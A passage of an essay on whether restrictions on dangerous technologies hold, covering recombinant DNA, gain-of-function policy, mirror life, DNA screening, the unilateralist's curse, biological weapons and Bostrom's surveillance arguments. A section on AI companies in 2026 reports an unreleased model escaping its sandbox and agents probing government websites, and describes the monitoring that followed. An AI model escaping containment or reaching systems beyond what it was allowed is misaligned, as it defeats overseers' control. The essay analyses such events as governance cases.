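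The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975, some 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced it with graded precautions. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) recommended letting most work proceed if its containment matched its estimated risk, and deferring a few experiments. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, an idea that Foresight later proposed for nanomachines. NIH turned the recommendations into rules for its grant holders in 1976 and began relaxing them in 1978. By the early 1980s, most experiments were exempt.

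The moratorium itself disrupted little research, but the rules that followed disrupted more. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene had to take its work to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, where contaminated samples ruined the attempt. The American company Genentech used chemically synthesised DNA, which the rules restricted less, and produced human insulin that same year. The rules set the Harvard team back badly but probably did not delay the drug by much.

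There is little sign that the moratorium reduced risk, because the risk seems to have been small. Experiments in the late 1970s suggested that the laboratory strains survived poorly outside the laboratory and that the inserted genes did not turn them into germs that could cause epidemics. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, later regretted it. But nobody had this evidence in 1974, and some of the experiments that supplied it were done because of the dispute. A fairer complaint is that the rules stayed strict for a while after the evidence had changed.

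Asilomar counts against von Neumann's claim that an industrial society will not accept restraint before a disaster. It is weaker evidence on whether restraint can last, because its organisers never meant the moratorium to be permanent. They were also lucky to act before Genentech opened in 1976 and brought the kind of commercial competition that, in Rees's view, made such restraint harder to repeat. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) traces how one early gene-transfer experiment both alarmed scientists and encouraged entrepreneurs.

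### American limits on virus research

After the dispute over the H5N1 papers, the United States faced a harder problem, because the worrying experiments belonged to an established field with obvious medical uses. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the government stopped funding certain "gain-of-function" experiments, which give an organism new or stronger properties. The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. It ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing such proposals individually.

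Even this narrow definition covered work that officials wanted to keep. The pause initially halted 21 projects, and NIH later let about half of them resume, including work on developing laboratory animals for testing MERS treatments. During the pause, there were fewer chances for an enhanced virus to escape from an American-funded laboratory. Nobody measured how much safer this made the world, and foreign or privately funded laboratories could continue. By 2019 the government had approved new funding for both groups behind the H5N1 experiments.

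A broader oversight policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order giving the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace that policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order also called for an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research". In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines had passed with no new policy and that NIH still appeared to be funding risky virology. American laboratories therefore spent more than a year under a suspension whose limits the government had not yet defined in detail.

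The replacement, dated 20 July 2026, abandons the approach of listing particular viruses. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) instead names seven outcomes:

- making an agent more harmful
- weakening immunity or a vaccine against it
- helping it resist treatment or avoid detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
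- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an eradicated or extinct agent

Federal agencies may not fund research that seeks or achieves one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of doing so, if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". They can fund work that only might produce such an outcome once an independent board is satisfied that it will not meet the definition of banned research. Scientists must assess their own projects in writing. If an experiment unexpectedly seems to meet that definition, they must stop it and report it within 24 hours. If they break the rules, their institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

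Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the change as a move from a limited list of regulated pathogens to a test based on consequences. A scientist can check a list in a minute, but a list misses anything its drafters did not foresee. Horsepox, for example, was not among the 15 agents covered by the earlier American rules on dual-use research. The new wording would cover the re-creation of an extinct virus, but it requires scientists to predict an experiment's results and then how those results might affect society. Microbiologists routinely breed drug-resistant bacteria to learn how a new antibiotic might fail. Two review boards could easily disagree about whether such a project counts as dangerous, potentially dangerous or neither, because the answer depends on a judgement about its consequences.

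The policy usefully counts an outcome as potential only if relevant experts would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but very unlikely. This resembles Gardiner's condition that a feared outcome be realistic. The policy is less clear about whether potentially dangerous work can go ahead. It allows funding for such work after review, yet defines the required safety plan as "not a plan on how to allow" it. Agencies will have to resolve this in their guidance.

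The policy lets researchers design novel organisms on a computer unless a foreign "entity of concern" is involved, but it covers proposals to build dangerous ones. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that officials will monitor such uses of AI without banning them. Von Neumann overlooked this separation between knowing and doing. The policy also leaves designs available to anyone willing to build them elsewhere.

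Private funding leaves a larger gap. Institutions that take federal funds must report dangerous work that others pay for, but the U.S. government only encourages wholly private laboratories to follow the same procedures. It acknowledges that stopping all such research would need new legislation. A company could still finance a project like the horsepox synthesis at a laboratory with no federal grants.

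It is too early to say whether the policy reduces risk. Counted from the policy's date, the deadlines are 18 October 2026 for creating the review board, mid-November for issuing guidance to research institutions, and mid-January 2027 for the institutions to set up their own reviews. The 2025 suspension remains in force until the new system is working. After that, the normal federal review should take up to 90 days. That delay is tolerable for a five-year project but serious for research on a new outbreak, so the policy allows faster reviews in emergencies.

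### Mirror life

Mirror life is a cleaner test of whether dangerous work can be separated from the science around it, because it does not exist yet. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems, predators and enzymes recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might fail to stop it. If it could find enough to eat, it might infect people, animals and plants and spread through ecosystems that could not control it.

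In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries described the danger of mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They called for a ban on any research that aims to produce such organisms, and asked funders to refuse to pay for it, according to *Reconsidering "Mirror Life"* in Issues in Science and Technology. The ban would lapse if compelling evidence showed that the organisms were safe. Two of the signatories later estimated in Think Global Health that the technology was 10 to 30 years away.

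Adamala and Glass explain in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began working towards a mirror cell around 2018, a goal they have since given up. They defend scientific freedom in general and point out that many useful discoveries in their field were unforeseen, but they consider this case an exception. Their change of mind carries some weight because people rarely exaggerate the danger of work they hope to do.

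The proposal has gathered wide support. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that participants in a 2025 conference marking the Asilomar anniversary signed a statement against creating mirror life, and that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. The American policy of July 2026 counts creating mirror organisms as making an agent more harmful, but only in a footnote, and the policy binds only federally funded work. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse.

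The disagreement is mostly about earlier stages. Mirror molecules are promising drugs in their own right because the body breaks them down slowly and reacts to them less. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (2025), Ting Zhu, a biochemist who builds such molecules at Westlake University in China, objected to an early ban. *Mirror Life* (2025), a blog post that summarises his article with approval, repeats his comparison of such a ban to banning alternating current before electrification. It also cites earlier biotechnologies that caused alarm but went on to bring benefits without the feared disasters.

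The comparison with electricity is weak for mirror organisms, because electricity does not reproduce and can be switched off. Past false alarms are also consistent with most feared technologies being safe and one being dangerous. But Zhu has a good case on mirror molecules, and his opponents largely agree with it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for global rules against the organisms while keeping useful mirror molecules legal.

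Dangerous work is hardest to separate from useful science when it falls between making mirror molecules and making a mirror organism. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, could make long mirror proteins cheaply, and Zhu expects that it would "probably drastically accelerate pharmaceutical discovery". But a mirror bacterium would also need one to live. According to Chemistry World, the 2024 authors answered that useful mirror molecules could be made by other means. They also want defensive research to avoid "essential precursors" of mirror life, but researchers disagree about which precursors are essential.

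Slides from a National Academies workshop propose a series of barriers on the route to mirror life, where scientists and the public would stop and decide whether to continue. The earliest barrier would forbid making even an ordinary ribosome from scratch. This would reliably stop progress towards mirror life but forfeit the benefits of research that involves no mirror molecules. A later barrier would preserve more research but allow work to come closer to mirror life. The slides point to human gene editing, where barriers have still allowed treatments for diseases such as sickle cell anaemia.

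Stopping at each barrier only works if people can tell how close they are. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, see few reliable warning signs, and argue that the organism might be impossible to contain once the first experiment succeeds. *Mirror Life* favours "adaptive governance", in which regulators watch closely and adjust as research proceeds. That has worked for dangers that start small. If Kalra and colleagues are right about the warning signs, it would fail here, because regulators would have nothing to adjust to until it was too late.

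A completed mirror ribosome would be one visible sign of progress toward a mirror cell, so it is a natural point for a firm pause. But according to BBC Science Focus, two separate fields are converging on the mirror cell, one making mirror molecules and the other trying to build ordinary cells from scratch. Once both had succeeded, making a mirror cell might take little further work. A pause at the mirror ribosome would therefore be more useful if it began before anyone could build an ordinary cell.

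Kalra and colleagues also reject secrecy, since the materials and skills are available around the world, and recommend open cooperation with China. They want the United States to promise not to create mirror life even if it suspects that another country is trying. This is the opposite of the Transhumanist FAQ's advice to develop a weapon that can't be banned before one's enemies do. The promise makes sense because a mirror bacterium would endanger its owner as much as anyone else and provide no protection against a rival's. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, and leaving regulation of the enabling technologies for later. Such commitments are easy to obtain now because very few people would lose anything by making them.

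### Screening DNA orders

Screening orders for synthetic DNA restricts a purchase without restricting the research itself. Laboratories usually buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Most orders pass without interruption, so honest researchers lose little beyond some waiting when a sequence is flagged. Many suppliers have screened orders voluntarily since about 2009.

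In 2024 the United States issued a framework that would have required recipients of federal research funding to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. An executive order in May 2025 sent it back for revision, as the Congressional Research Service notes, and the research policy of July 2026 does not require screening. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024, and the European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025. The Belfer Center recommends that the United States require screening of all orders longer than 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA, including orders from private companies. It also recommends licensing sensitive laboratory equipment, because buyers with their own DNA-making machines can bypass suppliers.

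Voluntary screening has not worked well in tests. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus with 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Better software could probably have caught most of these orders, but the companies had no obligation to use it. AI tools create a different problem because they can design proteins unlike any on a list. This pushes screeners from comparing sequences towards predicting what a sequence does. The American research policy made the same shift from lists to consequences, and screeners face the same uncertainty.

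Screening also cannot stop authorised work. The scientists who rebuilt horsepox were legitimate customers and would have passed a supplier's credential check. Screening is meant to keep dangerous material from people with no good reason to have it, and it leaves funders and governments to decide what qualified scientists should do.

### Forecasts with and without safeguards

There are too few human-caused epidemics on record to calculate how much screening would help. In 2025 the US-based Forecasting Research Institute instead asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records for their estimates, for a study called *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They then estimated how this would change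 if large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, reached certain abilities or if governments and companies adopted safeguards.

The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3 percent a year. This rose to 1.5 percent if AI models had several new abilities, including matching a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. It fell back to about 0.4 percent if DNA orders also had to be screened and the models were hard to misuse. If each figure stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3 percent at the baseline, 14 percent with capable models and no new safeguards, and 4 percent with both safeguards. On these estimates, two measures that leave most biological research alone would remove nearly all the added danger.

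The estimates deserve only modest trust. Most participants did not expect AI to beat human experts at the virology test until after 2030, but a separate trial found that a model had already done so, according to a TIME article reposted by Wish Pittsburgh. Participants were therefore treating a partly met condition as hypothetical. Their answers are also opinions about what would accompany a change, which may differ from what it would cause. And an epidemic with 100,000 deaths would be far from existential, so a safeguard that works well against common attackers might do less against the rare ones who could threaten everyone.

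A later randomised trial, run in mid-2025 by the research group Active Site, gave some evidence on the experts' judgement. It tested whether language models helped people perform laboratory tasks and found no significant overall advantage. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the generalist forecasters had predicted the results more accurately than the biosecurity and virology experts. Most participants in the forecasting study then slightly lowered their estimates for 2028. They thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial showed a fivefold improvement. The models in the Active Site trial are now more than a year old, so its result offers limited reassurance about current ones.

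### What makes a restriction separable

How well a restriction can separate dangerous work from the science around it seems to depend on four conditions. People must be able to tell what the restriction covers, and someone must control a physical step that the dangerous work requires. The forbidden activity should have few legitimate uses, and the restriction should take effect before an industry depends on that activity.

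| Restriction | Clear definition | Physical control point | Few legitimate uses | Earlier than the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Weak, but few laboratories could do the work | No | Just |
| Virus research, 2014 and 2026 | Fairly clear in 2014, less so in 2026 | Weak, since the rules act on grants | Disputed | No |
| Mirror life | Yes for the organism, no for its precursors | Weak, since materials are widely available | Yes for the organism | Yes |
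| DNA screening | Yes for known sequences | Strong where suppliers make the DNA | Yes for unauthorised buyers | No |

The conditions can partly replace one another. Screening began after the industry was established, but it is possible because orders pass through companies that can refuse them. The recombinant DNA moratorium covered many legitimate experiments, but it was short and the few laboratories concerned knew one another. Smallpox virus satisfies almost every condition, which helps to explain why its controls have lasted much longer than von Neumann's estimate.

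His argument is strongest for virus research. The same experiment can show how a natural virus might become dangerous and also produce a dangerous one, so no definition separates the two, and reviewers have to weigh each project. Seven outcomes have replaced the list, which moved that weighing from the people who write the rules to the people who apply them.

Dangerous work can also become harder to separate from the science around it over time. A ban on mirror organisms would hinder almost no useful research today, because the nearest such research is many steps away from creating one. As chemists make larger mirror molecules and other biologists learn to build ordinary cells, the gap between permitted research and a mirror organism will shrink. To keep the same margin of safety, regulators would then have to restrict earlier steps, which may by then be producing medicines.

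## Whether restrictions hold, and what enforcing them costs

A well-drawn restriction is useless if people ignore it. How much cheating is tolerable depends on the technology. The ozone layer can survive some, but a single escape of the self-copying robots that Bostrom feared would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

An imperfect ban can still delay a disaster. As an invented example, suppose that 100 laboratories could build such a robot and that each has a 1 percent chance per year of releasing it. The chance of a release within a year is about 63 percent. If a ban persuades 98 of the laboratories to stop, the yearly chance falls to about 2 percent, but the chance of a release within 50 years is still about 63 percent. The ban spreads one year's risk over 50 years, which helps only if somebody uses the time to build a defence.

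### The unilateralist's curse

Restraint can fail even when everybody means well. Suppose 10 laboratories could each carry out an experiment that would do more harm than good, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead. The chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. With 50 laboratories, it is about 92 percent. To bring the risk for 50 laboratories down to 5 percent, each would have to make the mistake only about once in a thousand times.

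Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many actors can take a step alone, the most optimistic one tends to decide for all. They compared it to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated the item's value. Honest errors alone cause the problem in their model, where no actor is selfish or biased towards action.

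In the model, each actor's estimate of a project's value is the true value plus a random error drawn from a bell curve. If the project is harmful by one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical error, a single actor will mistake it for a good project about 16 percent of the time. With four actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50 percent. If the project is harmful by three standard deviations, the chance that any of 50 actors makes this mistake is less than 7 percent. The curse is therefore worst for projects whose harm is moderate or hard to judge. Few well-meaning scientists would attempt an obviously disastrous experiment, though someone who wanted the harm might.

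The paper gives wild rabbits in Australia as one example. Many people could have introduced them, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who imported a dozen or two in 1859 for hunting and "a touch of home". They became the country's most reviled pest. The same pattern appeared in 1939, when Joliot-Curie decided to publish his fission measurements even though Szilard had asked physicists to keep quiet.

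The 92 percent figure assumes that the laboratories err independently. In practice they read the same papers and share many of the same mistakes, so one is less likely to differ from the rest. If all 50 always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a wrong decision would stay at 5 percent. The true figure lies between 5 and 92 percent, and it rises as more laboratories in more countries acquire the means.

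Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence or, if that is impossible, ask how good the project would look if everyone else had rejected it. In one version of the model, the best policy for each of four actors is to proceed only if the project seems at least one standard deviation better than neutral.

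An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) summed up another approach as "comply in action, defy in thought". Scientists can keep their own opinions but let somebody else decide. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the group's bias towards action, although nobody would adopt that rule. A more acceptable rule is to defer to laws and institutions that already exist for the purpose. This is a good argument for letting one review board judge a dangerous experiment, provided that a laboratory it turns down cannot apply to another board.

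The curse also applies when one actor can block a project that needs everyone's consent. Any permanent member of the United Nations Security Council, for example, can veto a resolution. A worldwide ban that every country must accept gives each one a similar veto, so the government that most underestimates the danger can block it.

Critics think the principle of conformity would suppress too much. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support conformity. The critics have a strong example in Holmes and Zhang's decision to release the coronavirus genome against official orders, which let vaccine designers start work at once. But the world could have survived if that decision had been a mistake, and the case for conformity is much stronger where a mistake could be irreversible.

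### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists warned that these gases would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, but governments later tightened it into a full phase-out. Every member of the United Nations has joined, and together they have eliminated about 99 percent of the substances it controls.

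A large industry depended on CFCs, but companies could develop substitutes, and the prospect of regulation gave them a reason to do so. DuPont, the largest producer, opposed early controls and later profited from the replacements. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid into a fund that helped poorer ones change their equipment. Much of the compliance came from the restriction itself, which made complying cheaper than refusing.

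Some producers cheated anyway. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, although production should have ended by 2010. Other researchers traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the authorities there acted. The ozone layer could tolerate a few years of extra emissions. The cheating was also unusually easy to detect, because the gas mixes into the atmosphere and instruments thousands of miles away can measure it. Such instruments could not detect a virus stored in a freezer.

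### Biological weapons

When the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, the Soviet Union, one of the three governments that held the treaty's official texts, was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and the whole programme employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Western governments had suspected cheating, especially after the Sverdlovsk anthrax leak, but they learned its scale only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

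The treaty therefore failed to restrain one of its two most powerful members. Most of the others appear to have complied, and no country has openly used biological weapons in war since. The treaty probably does not deserve all the credit, because many armies had little use for such weapons. They act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them. When President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, he gave up weapons his generals did not greatly value and kept his nuclear ones.

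The weapons were also difficult to make. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Fifty years of limited use are therefore weak evidence of how well the convention would hold if biological weapons became precise or easy to produce.

Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but negotiations ended in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the draft would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories. The convention was a poor candidate by the standard of the Transhumanist FAQ, which favours verifiable bans. But it forced the Soviet Union to hide its work, and it gives other governments grounds to act against a programme they discover.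 An unverifiable ban can be worth having if, as with this one, governments give up little by obeying it.

### Editing the genes of future children

Scientists can edit an embryo's genes so that the resulting child passes the changes on. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to begin pregnancies with edited embryos until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child followed in 2019.

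This was close to a pure case of the unilateralist's curse. Many laboratories had the necessary tools, and He Jiankui went ahead even though several American scientists knew of his plans and some had objected. Chinese guidelines already prohibited implanting edited embryos, but they carried no criminal penalty. A court instead punished him under the law on medical practice, sentencing him to three years in prison. China has since made such implantation a crime. In a survey published in 2020, 75 of the 96 countries that had a relevant policy prohibited it, and none expressly allowed it.

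Nobody has confirmed another birth from an edited embryo. Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced in 2019 that he wanted to edit embryos for implantation, but he did not go ahead after the health ministry called it premature. The public condemnation and the prison sentence probably deterred others, and they seem to have strengthened the rule.

Weak demand and technical difficulty also helped the ban on embryo editing hold. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can avoid passing it on by having a clinic test their embryos and implant a healthy one. Editing still risks unwanted changes, or changes in only some of an embryo's cells. Nevertheless, American start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing in 2025. The ban will be harder to maintain if they make the procedure safe and parents want it for more than avoiding disease.

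The breach that led to the 2018 births was survivable. The three children may face risks nobody can yet measure, but the rest of humanity is no worse protected than before, and governments had time to respond. A single breach of a ban on a self-spreading organism might cause a catastrophe before governments could act.

### Older renunciations

In his book *Enough* (2003), which opposed the genetic enhancement of people, the environmentalist Bill McKibben cited Ming China, Tokugawa Japan and the Amish as societies that had turned away from technologies they could have used. China stopped sending out its large ocean fleets in the fifteenth century. Japan's rulers restricted firearms from the seventeenth century, and each Amish community decides which modern devices to accept.

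The science journalist Ronald Bailey replied that McKibben's examples were flawed and, on close inspection, pointed to different conclusions. Much of the history supports him. Japan never gave up guns entirely, and many villages kept them to scare animals away from crops. Its rulers could manage with few guns because the country was at peace and they controlled its contact with foreigners. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan was badly outgunned, and it rearmed within a generation. China gave up its voyages because they were expensive and the court had a more urgent enemy on its northern border. Both decisions depended on strong rulers as well as weak demand.

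The Amish are a better example of voluntary choice. They show that people can accept some technologies and refuse others without a world government and without rejecting everything modern. Some Amish families in Pennsylvania with rare inherited diseases, for example, use a clinic that specialises in genetic medicine. But the Amish limit only what they use themselves, while their neighbours carry on inventing, so their approach doesn't help against a technology that endangers people who have refused it. McKibben's cases prove that renunciation is possible, which some of Joy's critics had denied, but no case required rivals to give up the same thing at the same time.

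### Restraint that leaves no trace

People tend to underestimate how often restrictions succeed, because when one succeeds, usually nothing happens. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, before any army had used them on a large scale. Few people remember the agreement. After scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many observers expected a cloned child within a few years, but nobody has produced a verified one. The recombinant DNA moratorium is well known, but mainly because of the conference its organisers held.

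This bias is a reason to distrust claims that no technology can ever be stopped. But two other mistakes can make restrictions look more effective than they are. A restriction can appear to hold because the cheating is secret, as the biological weapons treaty did for more than a decade. It can also get credit for an outcome that would have happened anyway. Human cloning is illegal in many countries, but it is also dangerous for the mother and child, and few parents want it. Counting the technologies people have left alone doesn't distinguish these cases from restrictions that worked. Restrictions on technologies that powerful organisations badly want and know how to build are a more informative test.

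### AI companies in 2026

Artificial intelligence currently offers such a test. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, slowed its own work in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company's safety rules class as "Critical".

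According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It also halted work in which models could run code or reach the internet, and let each task resume only after a separate check.

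OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20 percent. Staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it was false. The company also reported that the restrictions caused significant costs and delays to its research, though it moved safety research to the secured systems first. These burdens are small compared with those of giving up the technology.

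A rule OpenAI had written for itself, together with a frightening incident, led it to pause work on models it wanted and was already building. Weak demand and technical difficulty therefore don't explain the pauses. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling" to meet its standards. In September it paused again after its agents had probed government websites, the second such pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

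The need for a second pause suggests that the first had not solved the problem. Companies can also weaken the rules they set for themselves. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, paused some of its training in 2026, but earlier that year it had weakened its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would not stop if a competitor was close behind. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to coordinate its pace. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House later that month is voluntary, so any of them can withdraw when restraint hurts its business. Rees expected the same competitive pressure to defeat voluntary restraint in biology.

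### Force as a last resort

Bostrom thought that persuasion might not be enough for the most dangerous technologies. His example was the assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom. He wanted governments to limit its uses until defences were ready. If most of the research behind it were already public, he thought, other laboratories would soon catch up with the first to build one, and someone would eventually release a replicator that destroyed the biosphere.

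Bostrom expected most countries to accept such limits. He argued that the others should first face diplomatic pressure. If that failed, a powerful state or a coalition would have to threaten force and, if necessary, use it, even against a country that had attacked nobody. He regarded developing such a technology without adequate controls as an act of aggression, more dangerous to the world than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He also thought the attack should go no further than necessary, and that the attackers might owe compensation to the country's people, who would bear little of the blame.

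If all his assumptions were true, the conclusion would be hard to resist, since preventing extinction matters more than respecting national sovereignty. But a government would have to know they were true. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq largely because they believed it had chemical and biological weapons and was reviving its nuclear programme. Inspectors afterwards found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. Evidence about a laboratory that needs neither rare materials nor large factories would probably be worse.

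The unilateralist's curse makes this more troubling. Suppose five powerful states could each launch a preventive attack, and each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it must. The chance of at least one unjustified attack is then about 23 percent. The state most alarmed by the evidence would decide for everyone. If its target had nuclear weapons, the attack could start the kind of war that Bostrom counted among existential risks.

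A threat of force may also drive restricted work into hiding. After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb, though historians disagree about how far it had intended to go before the attack. Bostrom's argument supports agreeing in advance on who may authorise force, and on what evidence, much better than it supports letting any one country decide alone.

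### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Attacking another country does not stop a dangerous individual at home. Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) addresses this problem by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot uninvent a technology.

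Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes". Nuclear bombs require material that is very hard to produce, but he imagines a world where anyone could make one from glass, metal and a battery. A few people in any large population would use one, out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. He calls those who would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Threats of punishment would not stop them, and nobody could remove all the glass and metal from the world.

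According to Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people have widely different motives. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

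Different dangers require different degrees of control. When harm builds up from millions of small actions, as with greenhouse gases, a government can punish polluters afterwards and let a few escape. The ozone treaty tolerated cheating for the same reason. If states have strong motives to strike first, watching citizens will not help, and the world needs an authority that can restrain governments. Police would have to stop nearly every attempt in advance only where a lone individual can cause mass destruction.

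Bostrom again rejects general relinquishment, as he did in 2002, but supports narrower limits. For example, he would discourage research on separating uranium with lasers, because the harm from a cheaper way to make bomb material would far outweigh the benefit of slightly cheaper nuclear power. Such limits can remove only the dangers that somebody has foreseen. He argues that protecting civilisation against dangers in general would require both extremely effective policing and effective global governance.

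Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after a prison design in which guards can watch every inmate. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that at $140 per person per year the system would cost less than 1 percent of world output. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be nearly $1.1 trillion, or slightly over 1 percent at market exchange rates, so his point about affordability roughly holds. The expense would be minor compared with the system's other harms.

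Bostrom also considers waiting until a black ball appears before building a surveillance system. But the system would take years to build, while a scientific paper and a popular explanation of how to misuse its findings might appear within days of each other. Governments could instead build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to switch the rest on.

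### The danger of permanent tyranny

A system able to stop every terrorist could also be used to suppress all dissent. Past tyrannies have ended through revolt, defeat by other countries or the death of a ruler. A world government with complete surveillance would have no foreign enemies and could detect a revolt when people first discussed it. Even if it killed nobody, such a government would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's own definition if it lasted.

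Bostrom acknowledges the danger and that a world government would be a single point of failure. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone can use the system, and giving each body only the information it needs. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. These hopes are reasonable, but he gives no example of an institution that has held so much power and kept to such limits. He also says that he has set out one consideration in favour of surveillance and has not judged whether it would be desirable overall.

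His definition of devastation may make surveillance look more worthwhile than it is. Humanity could recover from most events that killed 15 percent of people, but not from a permanent tyranny. Suppose, with invented figures, that surveillance cut the chance of devastation this century from 20 percent to 5 percent, and that humanity would never recover from one in ten such disasters. Surveillance would then reduce existential risk by 1.5 percentage points. If it also created a 3 percent chance of permanent tyranny, it would save many lives on average but increase existential risk overall.

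To stay in power, the rulers of a state created to block a few dangerous lines of research would want better weapons and AI than anyone else, so they might develop the technologies they forbade to others. They would also have reason to suppress harmless inventions that gave their rivals wealth or influence. The state could end up enforcing the general halt that Bostrom opposes.

The astronomer Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that repression may also produce more people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. To reduce the threat, he therefore favours opposing totalitarian movements rather than expanding police powers.

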